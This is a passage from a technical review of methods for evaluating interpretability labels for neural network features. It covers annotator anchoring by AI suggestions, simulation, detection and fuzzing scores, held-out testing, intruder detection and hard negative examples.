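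Planting wrong suggestions separates the two explanations, provided that another group judges the same items without help. Good advice cannot explain why people get an item wrong more often after seeing a wrong answer to it. The size of the effect can be expressed as the share of correct answers that a wrong suggestion spoils:

$$\text{pull} = 1 - \frac{\text{share correct after a wrong suggestion}}{\text{share correct without one}}$$

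In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, 169 students judged whether each of 60 tissue images had more dark or more light cells. Half of them saw an AI's advice, which was right for 50 images and wrong for the other ten. Students who saw the advice misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten, compared with 0.69 for students who didn't, so the wrong advice led to errors on about 16% of the images they would otherwise have classified correctly. Students varied widely in how much they followed the advice.

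The pull was larger in a more subjective task. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read witness statements and rated the probability of a defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI gave the wrong answer in one of three cases. On that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards, a pull of 44%.

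Of the 76 people who saw the AI's wrong answer first, only 15 accepted it outright, while 26 gave the correct answer and 35 chose "medium". Counting only accepted suggestions would therefore miss most of the harm. A pre-registered repeat with 260 people used a scale from 0 to 100. Participants who judged first gave defendants whom the witnesses cleared an average rating of 18, compared with 28 from those who had seen the wrong advice.

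Correct advice helped in the first experiment. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of people who saw its answer first got both right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. Suggestions can therefore improve the average answer while making people worse at catching the machine's mistakes.

Which effect matters more depends on why the team uses human annotators. A team that wants a usable label for every feature may reasonably accept some anchoring. But anchoring undermines the test if the team is using human labels to judge how good the automated ones are.

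A second design needs no planted errors. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, used two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. For each of 360 sentences, one trained annotator wrote an analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. Two others each corrected the output of one parser. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis in front of them. The researchers then scored both parsers against all three corrected versions:

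| Starting point of the answer key | Score of the Turbo parser | Score of the RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| A person's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Each parser outscored the other on the key made from its own output, which would not have happened if reviewers had corrected every error. Each also scored higher on the other's key than on the human one, probably because the two programs share some tendencies.

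A fifth annotator ranked the three versions wherever they differed, without knowing their sources. In 57% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the parser and the type of decision, annotators in this role preferred the version that a person had started. Anchoring therefore lowered the quality of the work, even though the annotators had months of practice.

Some people do resist suggestions. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that students corrected many of a model's labels, and takes this as a sign that they were less susceptible to its errors. But the number of corrections does not show how many wrong labels the students accepted, or how many of those they would have got right without seeing the suggestion.

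### Ways to limit the effect

The simplest control is to have people judge first and reveal the suggestion later. Gao and colleagues, citing the experiments by Choi and Schroeder, had annotators label each text before seeing any model output. A senior expert then reviewed a selection of disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This procedure preserves an independent judgement and still lets the model's output reveal omissions. Gao and colleagues did not compare it with showing the suggestions from the start, so their study does not measure how much it helps.

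Agudo's first experiment shows why the first judgement must stay on record. People judged a case alone, then saw the AI's wrong answer and could revise their verdict. The share who were right fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who saw the AI's answer first. A labelling tool that lets an interpreter overwrite the first label would lose most of the benefit of judging alone first. Tools should store both labels with their times, so that readers can see what changed after the interpreter saw the machine's suggestion.

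Judging before seeing the machine's suggestion may add little time. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists used an AI tool to help find abnormalities in X-rays, and making a provisional decision before seeing its findings did not lengthen the task. Langner's annotators took longer without suggestions, but they had to produce 24 answers per text instead of checking 24 existing ones. Writing a feature label from scratch is probably closer to the Polish task.

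Another option is to hide the suggestion for a random share of items. This lets a project measure its own anchoring, though it does not protect the remaining items. If a team labels 1,000 features, hides the automated label for 200 of them, and the judgements are independent, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points between the two groups. Vicente and Matute's carry-over result suggests that this comparison would underestimate the effect, because interpreters would apply habits learned from the visible labels to the features whose labels are hidden. None of these studies tested random hiding as a routine safeguard.

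Showing several rival labels might make people think harder about which one fits. Schroeder and colleagues suggest offering alternatives or displaying the model's confidence, but they did not test either. Berzak's results give some indirect support. Judges preferred the human version 74% to 85% of the time when a reviewer had approved a choice that only one parser made, but only 52% to 58% of the time when both parsers had made the same choice. Disagreement between machines may therefore signal that a suggestion needs checking.

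Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that their labels are correct when the models are similar. In Schroeder's study, the labels from GPT-4 and Llama matched each other with an F1 score of 0.62, but neither model scored above 0.47 against unaided people. Two automated labels for a feature could easily contain the same error, especially if both models were given the same top-activating examples.

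Researchers can also plant wrong suggestions throughout a task to check whether people are paying attention. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a spelling error, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Everyone saw suggestions, so the low rate could reflect anchoring, the difficulty of the rules, or both.

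Beck also found that participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer of them, although their overall accuracy did not suffer. Rejecting a feature label usually means writing a better one, which is more work than typing a number. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect. Participants with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduces how much people adopt an AI's bias, although its participants were not experts.

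An absurd planted label, such as "cooking" for the court-citation feature, would be easy to spot, so interpreters would look more resistant to suggestion than they are. The over-broad label "legal writing" is more realistic, but for the test to be fair, interpreters would also have to see contracts or statutes on which the feature does not activate.

### When the judge is a model

Language models do much of the judging in feature research, so it matters whether a visible answer sways them too. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three models score decisions about whether two database entries describe the same thing, such as a film, from 0 to 10. They then reversed each decision without changing the evidence. Under their more detailed instructions, the score moved by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the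 model and data.

Large shifts alone do not show anchoring, because the models had to say whether the displayed decision was correct, and a good judge should change its score when a correct decision is replaced with a wrong one. Ravideshik and Kejriwal make this point and note that the shifts went in both directions. The clearest sign that models followed the displayed answer came from one combination of dataset and matching system, where the entries had nearly identical names and the instructions were minimal.

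When the researchers hid the decision and asked the models to make their own, the models separated matches from non-matches almost perfectly on some of the data. But asking the models to decide also changed the task, so hiding the original decision may not account for all of the improvement.

A model has to be given a feature label to score it, so the information worth hiding is another judge's score or verdict. To run the equivalent experiment on a model that writes labels, researchers would add an earlier label to its instructions for a random half of the features and make some of those labels wrong. This would be much cheaper than a study with people.

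### What a trial with features would need

Several feature studies had people work either with a machine's interpretation or without one, but none of them randomly assigned people to the two conditions. The raters for Liu and colleagues always saw the machine's interpretation, while the annotators in *C²R* wrote their own. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people worked out for themselves what two features of an image model responded to, using five strongly activating images for each. The three experts observed by Kim and colleagues chose what to read first.

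The number of judgements required depends mainly on the size of the effect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of features on which interpreters end up with the machine's answer when it is hidden and when it is visible. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

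judgements. An effect as large as 44% against 72% would need about 45 per group. Those percentages are Choi's average kappas treated as if they were simple shares, so they indicate only the rough scale. A difference of 50% against 60% would need about 385.

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent. In practice, one interpreter may accept most suggestions and another very few, so 20 judgements from one person carry less information than one each from 20 people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by a design effect of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of judgements per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Beck and colleagues planned their study with a design effect of 1.25. If each interpreter labels 20 features and the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95:

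| Difference to detect | Independent judgements per group | Design effect 1.25 | Design effect 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% against 72% | 45 | 56 | 88 |
| 50% against 60% | 385 | 481 | 751 |

At 20 features each, 88 judgements would come from only five people per group, and one unusually trusting person could distort the result. Recruiting more people and giving each fewer features would be safer. Alternatively, every interpreter could see the automated label for a random half of their features. Differences between people would then largely cancel out, but the labels they see could influence how they label the other features, which would shrink the measured effect. In either design, both groups should label the same features, because some are much easier than others.

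To separate anchoring from good advice, a trial also needs wrong labels, and only judgements of features with wrong labels count towards the required number. If a quarter of the automated labels are wrong, each group must make 1,540 judgements to yield 385 useful ones, before any correction for correlation. Making most of the labels wrong would reduce the total, but interpreters would soon stop trusting them.

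Participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* spent an average of 25 minutes on two features, including time estimating the features' activity. At that pace, a trial with two groups of 45 judgements would take about 19 hours, and one with two groups of 385 would take about 160 hours. Most research groups could run the smaller trial, and it could detect an effect as large as the one Choi and colleagues reported.

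Feature labelling has an advantage over the text studies because a feature's activity is on record for every text that researchers run through the network. A trial could therefore check whether labels written with a suggestion in view predict that activity better or worse than labels written without one. Choi and Schroeder could measure only how far people moved towards the model, because there is no independent record of which topics a paragraph about AI policy contains.

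## Fixing the label before testing it on unseen examples

Researchers can look up a feature's activity on any text, so they can test a label by using it to predict that activity. Most automated labelling since 2023 works this way. One model writes a label from some examples. A second model reads the label, but not those examples, and predicts where the feature fires in other text. A program then compares the predictions with the feature's recorded activity. Fixing the label before the test begins removes the easiest way of adjusting it to fit the results.

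### Predicting activity token by token

The procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps. The team ran 50,000 pieces of text through the network and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a short label. In a separate role, the simulator, GPT-4 then used the label to predict the neuron's activity on each token of the test text. The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the true activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

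$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in proportion to the neuron's activity, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons. Even the high scores overstated how accurate the labels were. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own scoring and found that the labels had a precision of 0.64, meaning that the neuron did not activate in 36% of the cases where its label implied it would.

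A label can score well and still be too broad, partly because of the text used to test it. Neurons and features fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mixture of top-activating examples and random text. Bricken and colleagues point out that, for a sparse feature, this mixture mostly tests whether the simulator can distinguish strong activity from none.

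Bricken and colleagues used Claude to label SAE features and then to predict each feature's activations from its label. They gave Claude new text and withheld the true activations, so that the label was its only source of information about the feature's activity. Each feature had 60 test examples of nine tokens, giving 540 predictions. They drew half of the examples from across the whole range of activation strengths. They scored the predictions with Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size. If Claude predicted the same value for every token, the correlation was undefined and the feature got 0.

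Claude also used the same labels to predict which tokens a feature makes more likely to come next. It chose between the feature's top tokens and random ones, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is harder to pass by accident because Claude had written the labels from examples of where the features fire.

Researchers can check for leaks by giving the simulator another feature's label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, the average correlation over 49 features was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so nearly all of the score came from the labels. The positional shortcut in Neuronpedia's stored tests, described earlier, seems to have done little harm. The scoring models rarely followed it on items where it gave the wrong answer, although there were only 16 such items per model.

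A leak-free test can still prefer the wrong label. EleutherAI, a research group that published an early version of its scoring methods in July 2024, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose it fires equally strongly on ten tokens, five after each word, and the simulator follows each label perfectly:

| Label | Score on 540 test tokens with 2 other uses of "stop" | Score on 100,000 tokens with 90 other uses of "stop" |
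|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The over-broad label scores better on the small test because the sample contains few of the cases that would show it is too broad. Bricken and colleagues weighted their examples to correct for over-representing text on which the feature fires, but weighting cannot help if the sample contains no other use of "stop".

### Detection and fuzzing

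Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with an open model would cost $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation, but $588 and $676 by two simpler methods, detection and fuzzing. In both, the scoring model answers a yes-or-no question instead of predicting an activation strength.

In detection, the scoring model reads the label and several excerpts and decides which excerpts make the feature fire. EleutherAI's version used 50 firing excerpts, five from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 20 random silent ones. A scorer that always answered yes would be right on 71% of these, so they reported balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight:

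$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{firing excerpts accepted}}{\text{all firing excerpts}} + \frac{\text{silent excerpts rejected}}{\text{all silent excerpts}}\right)$$

In the earlier court-citation example, the label "legal writing" is too broad because the feature is silent on most legal writing, but the label still does very well on this test. It fits 95% of the firing excerpts and 1.6% of the silent ones, so a perfect scorer would average about 97% balanced accuracy. In 73% of tests, none of the 20 silent excerpts would contain legal writing. EleutherAI acknowledged that random silent text is a weak test of precision, and the obvious remedy is to use harder examples.

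In fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. For the excerpt "the judge relied on Smith v. Jones in her ruling", a correct item might mark "Smith v. Jones" and an incorrect one "in her ruling". The label "court citations" lets the scorer pick the correct item, but "legal writing" doesn't because it fits the whole sentence. Fuzzing doesn't catch a label that names the right token but leaves out the context the feature needs. EleutherAI used 70 excerpts that all activated the feature, 50 with correct marks and 20 with incorrect ones. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "stop" would pass every time, because no excerpt shows "stop" without one of those words before it.

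Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests because a label can identify the right tokens in the wrong contexts, or the reverse. They also asked people to rate from 1 to 4 how well a label described a feature's activity in particular excerpts. Across 81 labels, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. In EleutherAI's earlier fuzzing experiments, however, the scorer failed badly at recognising incorrect marks, even though these were on randomly chosen tokens.

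Testing across the whole activation range showed that labels written only from top-activating examples were narrow. They scored lower on average than labels written from a broader sample, and did worst on weak activations. Paulo and colleagues note that testing only on the strongest examples would have hidden this difference. Unseen examples tend to confirm a label when they are chosen with the same bias as the examples used to write it.

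### What recent studies withhold

A stricter split separates whole articles instead of excerpts. Two excerpts from one article may share names, phrases and a subject, so a label that describes the article can pass a test on unseen excerpts from it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used one set of Wikipedia articles to write labels and another to test them, each with about 500,000 tokens. They used a third set to choose which features to study. None of the articles were in the SAEs' training sample.

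For each feature, the explaining model received up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The other model then scored up to 50 examples where the feature fired and 50 where it was silent. Delisle and Tan measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random firing example gets a higher score than a random silent one. With guessing, this probability is 0.5.

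They also had two models, Qwen and Mistral, swap roles. The experiment compared ordinary SAEs with ones trained after removing the single direction that accounted for most of the variation in the activations. The change in AUROC for the 100 most important features depended on who explained and who judged:

| Network | Qwen explains, Mistral judges | Mistral explains, Qwen judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.257 | +0.049 |
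| Pythia-1.4B | +0.181 | +0.074 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.200 | +0.113 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.093 | −0.097 |

The change went in the same direction under both arrangements for all eight networks in the study, so the direction is fairly credible. The size of the change is much less certain, because the improvement for GPT-2 was five times as large under one arrangement as under the other. Testing only one pair of models would have produced a single number and hidden this difference.

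*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) gives an AI agent the reverse of a labelling task. The agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 candidates. It can write its own test texts, measure features on them and revise its choice as often as it likes before submitting one feature. The benchmark then tests that feature on texts the agent has never seen. These evaluation texts and a reference feature chosen by experts stay fixed throughout, and the agent has no internet access.

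The ten agents did well at finding features that distinguish the concept from similar or unrelated text. The best, Kimi K3, scored 92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for the expert features. They were much worse at finding features that push the model's output towards the concept when artificially activated, where the best score was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the expert features. If the agents had graded themselves on their own test texts, we could not tell how much of their success at distinguishing the concept came from choosing easy texts. An agent could still have learned about some of the expert features in training, because they come from Neuronpedia, which is public.

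### Choices that the split leaves open

Withholding the test examples fixes the label but not the rest of the procedure. Someone still has to choose the text, the sample of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the label. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied these choices for about 250 features in each of two networks, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For each kind of score they calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features:

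$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

A value near 1 means features keep their scores when the researchers change something that shouldn't matter. A value near 0 means a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. The table gives the result for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

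| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of firing examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Paraphrase of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores were stable when the label was paraphrased, as they should be, because its meaning stays the same, but fuzzing scores were not. The low stability across random draws is more worrying, since there is no reason to prefer one draw over another. The draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus-8B, the source of the text accounted for 50% and the type of SAE for 11%.

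Some variation between sources is legitimate, since a feature for programming syntax should behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But this can't explain much of the disagreement between the Pile and C4, two general collections that both contain a lot of web text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 less than random selection would predict.

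The study may overstate the problem for larger projects. Each of its collections had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. A smaller collection has fewer firing examples to choose from, so chance probably matters more. Average scores were also much steadier than individual ones. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text.

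Average scores are therefore more trustworthy than individual ones. When a team averages over many features to describe a whole dictionary, much of the noise cancels out. A team that picks the ten best-scoring features for closer study is partly selecting features that scored well by chance. Two lists of ten features chosen at random from 250 would share 0.4 features on average, and for simulation and detection scores, the overlap between top-ten lists from different draws was close to that or lower. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend testing stability before attributing a difference in scores to the SAEs. A researcher who tried several sources of text and reported only the most favourable result would also mislead readers, even if every label was final before its test.

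### Features of untrained networks

A good score on unseen text also doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same networks with random weights, then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

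In the largest network, the fuzzing AUROC for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small networks. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that replaced a token's usual representation with fresh random numbers at every occurrence. The same word then had a different representation each time, which left little for a label to describe.

The labels for the random networks were probably often correct. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations wherever it appears, so an SAE can learn an easily described feature for it. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. In trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Fuzzing and detection scores don't account for this difference.

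Heap and colleagues cite the one-layer network of Bricken and colleagues as a case where automated scores did separate trained from random networks. But as described earlier, the automated scores in that study favoured the shuffled network, while the human rater favoured the trained one. Both studies support the practical lesson that a high average score means little until researchers know what a random network would score. Making that comparison requires training another SAE, and it tests the scoring method as a whole, so it can't identify which individual features are trivial.

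### Using a test set more than once

Test examples no longer count as unseen once someone uses the results to change the labels or the labelling method. Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores to tune the labelling procedure and to train models to write better explanations. Heap and colleagues describe a system that writes several labels for each neuron and trains a model on the highest-scoring ones. OpenAI also raised scores by having GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its labels. These are sensible ways to improve labels, but the scores used to guide those choices will tend to be too high.

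The size of the inflation depends on how noisy the test is. Suppose a researcher tries $k$ labels that are all equally good, with a true score of $\mu$, and keeps the one that scores best. If the measured scores have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's expected score is about

$$\mu + c_k\,\sigma$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten labels. Take labels that classify 80% of both firing and silent excerpts correctly. With 50 firing and 20 silent excerpts, $\sigma$ is 5.3 percentage points, so the best of ten will appear to score 88%. With 100 of each, $\sigma$ falls to 2.8 points and the winner will appear to score 84%. On fresh examples its expected score is 80% in both cases.

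These figures are near the upper end of what selection alone would produce. Ten labels tested on the same excerpts often make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance and choosing the best one inflates its score less. Repeated revision can inflate the score more, because an interpreter who reads the failed excerpts can write exceptions for them into the label.

The usual solution is to split the text into three parts, one for writing labels, one for choosing between them and one for a single final test. SAEScientist-Bench comes close to this, since agents revise freely on their own texts and the hidden set tests only the final choice. But the hidden set will also become less reliable as a test if developers keep adjusting their agents in response to the benchmark's scores. Fresh examples of common features are easy to find in a large corpus, but for a feature that fires once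 in a million tokens, collecting 50 new firing examples would take about 50 million tokens of text.

### Finding the intruder without a label

A poor score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the label is bad or that the scoring model misread the label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove the label. A judge sees five 32-token excerpts. Four make the feature fire with similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, makes other features fire but not this one. The judge has to pick the intruder, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

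The task doesn't require anyone to put the pattern into words, so no label can anchor the judge or be reworded afterwards. Each question also has a correct answer. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They shuffled the features so that they would rarely see the same one several times in a row, and hid how strongly each set of excerpts activated the feature.

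People found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time among the strongest examples. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features in much the same order as people did (Spearman correlation 0.85). On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. Claude usually found fewer intruders than people did, so its scores are better for ranking features than for estimating how many a person would understand.

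The correlation of 0.85 is higher than the 0.69 between fuzzing and human ratings, but the comparison is biased towards intruder detection because people and models did the same task there, whereas people in the fuzzing study rated labels. The choice of model also matters. Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of intruders, barely better than guessing. A method that uses less compute, measuring the similarity of excerpts with a small embedding model, correlated at only 0.48 with the human scores.

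Intruder detection has some of the same weaknesses as the other tests. The excerpts have marked tokens, where the feature fires in the four real examples and at random in the intruder. Random marks may look odd even to a judge who has no idea what the feature does, and a test with marked excerpts from several unrelated features would show how often that happens. The intruder would also be very easy to spot for a feature that fires on a single word, so features from random networks might score well here too. Because the judge never sees a label, a high score doesn't show that the feature's label on Neuronpedia is right.

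## Testing labels on inputs where the feature should stay silent

As the court-citation example showed, an interpreter who reads only text on which a feature fires can't discover that its label is too broad. In a common check, researchers show raters the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label describes them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the resulting score is the share of those inputs that the label covers, so it doesn't depend on what the label implies about the rest of the data.

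In one example, a neuron fires on only the three pets among six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo). The labels "pet" and "animal" both cover all three pets, so both get a perfect score on the pictures where the neuron fires. But "animal" also covers the three pictures where the neuron is silent. The label "dog" is too narrow, because the neuron fires on the cat as well as both dogs.

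### Scores that miss an over-broad label

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks and applied them to 18 scores used to evaluate labels. Both checks start from a correct label, written as a list of the inputs it covers. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of those inputs, which makes the label too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in simulations and for real units from vision and language models.

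Only five scores clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy and AUROC, which the detection studies in the previous section reported, failed the Extra Labels Test.

They failed because most units fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on a share $p$ of inputs, and a perfect label doubles in size. The added inputs make up $p/(1-p)$ of the silent ones, and balanced accuracy gives the silent inputs half the weight, so

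$$\text{fall in balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a feature that fires on 1% of inputs, the fall is only half a percentage point, even though the feature is now silent on half of the inputs the label covers. At 0.1%, the fall is a twentieth of a point, too small to count in the test. When a unit fired on more than 10% of inputs, every score detected the extra labels except the one that uses only firing inputs, but few SAE features fire nearly that often.

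The court-citation feature shows the same pattern. Suppose a second interpreter labels it "court citations", and this label fits the same 95 excerpts as "legal writing" among those where the feature fires. Among the excerpts where the feature is silent, suppose "court citations" fits only 5, compared with 155 for "legal writing".

| Score on all 10,000 excerpts | "Legal writing" | "Court citations" |
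|---|---|---|
| Share of firing excerpts covered | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.967 | 0.975 |
| Overall agreement | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| Correlation | 0.595 | 0.949 |
| F1 | 0.543 | 0.950 |
| Intersection over union | 0.373 | 0.905 |

By the first three scores, the labels are almost equally good. The last three show a large difference.

A sound scoring method can become unreliable when the test inputs are poorly chosen. Correlation passed both checks on the full data but failed the Extra Labels Test when half the inputs came from the unit's strongest activations, as in OpenAI's original procedure. The researchers also scored correct and incorrect labels for units whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Correlation reached 0.88 on the full data and 0.66 with the mixed sample, on a scale where 1 means that every correct label scored higher than every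 incorrect one and guessing gives about 0. Using only inputs where the unit fired gave a similar result to the mixed sample, at 0.67.

Real over-broad labels don't add inputs at random, but the results were essentially the same when the team used real broader categories. Passing the test is also only a minimum requirement for a score. The larger difficulty is that the scores that pass take a lot of work to compute. They require judging whether the label fits each input in a representative set, and the feature will be silent on nearly all of those inputs.

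### Why random silent text rarely helps

In the court-citation example, so few of the silent excerpts fit "legal writing" that a random sample of ten has only a 15% chance of including at least one. An interpreter would need to read about 190 silent excerpts to have a 95% chance of finding one.

The team behind *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, led by Jing Huang, made the same calculation for OpenAI's neuron labels. They imagined a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a label that reads "years 2000 and 2001". The standard test used five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. If a share $q$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the test includes at least one with probability

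$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If "2001" appears in one of every thousand excerpts, 99.5% of tests would miss the error, and the label could get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

Larger dictionaries make this worse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that over-broad labels become a more severe problem as features get sparser and more specific. Suppose a narrower feature fires on one excerpt in 10,000 instead of one in 100, and its label is over-broad in the same proportion as "legal writing". A test using ten random silent excerpts would then reveal the fault about once in 650 tests.

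One solution is to write labels that a program can check. The same paper tried labels made of short word sequences with wildcards. A program can find every match in a corpus and count how often the feature is silent on them, so no one has to sample. Such patterns work for "don't stop" but can't express "sarcastic praise", and the paper leaves the equivalent test for ordinary English labels to future work.

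### Hard negatives

Hard negatives, which are silent texts that closely resemble a feature's firing examples, make the test much stricter. If all 20 silent excerpts in a detection test came from the 155 that fit "legal writing", a judge that applied that label perfectly would wrongly accept all of them. The label's balanced accuracy would fall from 97% to about 48%, while "court citations" would still score about 96%.

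Researchers can search for hard negatives by meaning, taking passages that are on the label's subject or similar to the firing examples and keeping those on which the feature is silent. They can also search by direction, finding another feature whose direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ is close to that of the feature under test and taking text on which only the other feature fires.

Searching by direction works because features with similar directions often have related meanings. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, close to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. A single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest SAE corresponded to eleven narrower ones in their largest. Another post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes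 clusters of features that appear to represent similar concepts but activate in different contexts. A label that can't distinguish a feature from others in its cluster is too broad to identify it.

Delisle and Tan repeated their detection test with harder negative examples. For each feature, they used up to 50 excerpts on which the feature was silent but another feature with a similar direction fired. For randomly chosen features from ordinary SAEs, the average AUROC over eight networks fell from 0.79 to 0.68 with Qwen's labels and from 0.76 to 0.68 with Mistral's. The harder examples removed 30% to 40% of the margin above guessing. Some of that fall may come from the judging model, which can misapply a good label when the texts are similar.

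The change also affected the paper's comparison between ordinary SAEs and ones trained without the dominant direction. The table sets the changes in AUROC given earlier beside those with hard negatives:

| Network | Qwen explains, random negatives | Qwen explains, hard negatives | Mistral explains, random negatives | Mistral explains, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.257 | +0.222 | +0.049 | −0.010 |
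| Pythia-1.4B | +0.181 | +0.146 | +0.074 | +0.077 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.200 | +0.120 | +0.113 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.093 | −0.181 | −0.097 | −0.198 |

With hard negatives, the two arrangements of the models agree on the direction of the change for only five of the eight networks, instead of all eight. When Mistral writes the labels, the improvement for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B disappears, and the loss for Llama-3.1-8B doubles. Delisle and Tan discuss only the random negatives in their main text and report the hard ones in an appendix, without confidence intervals. The intervals for random negatives extend about 0.04 to 0.07 on either side of the estimate, so −0.010 and −0.004 are best read as no change.

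Hard negatives can make comparisons between SAEs unfair because each SAE supplies its own neighbouring features, and one dictionary may have closer neighbours than another. Labels for the modified Llama SAE may have scored worse partly because their test was harder. Using the same texts for both SAEs would remove some of that difference, but each feature under test would still have to be silent on them.

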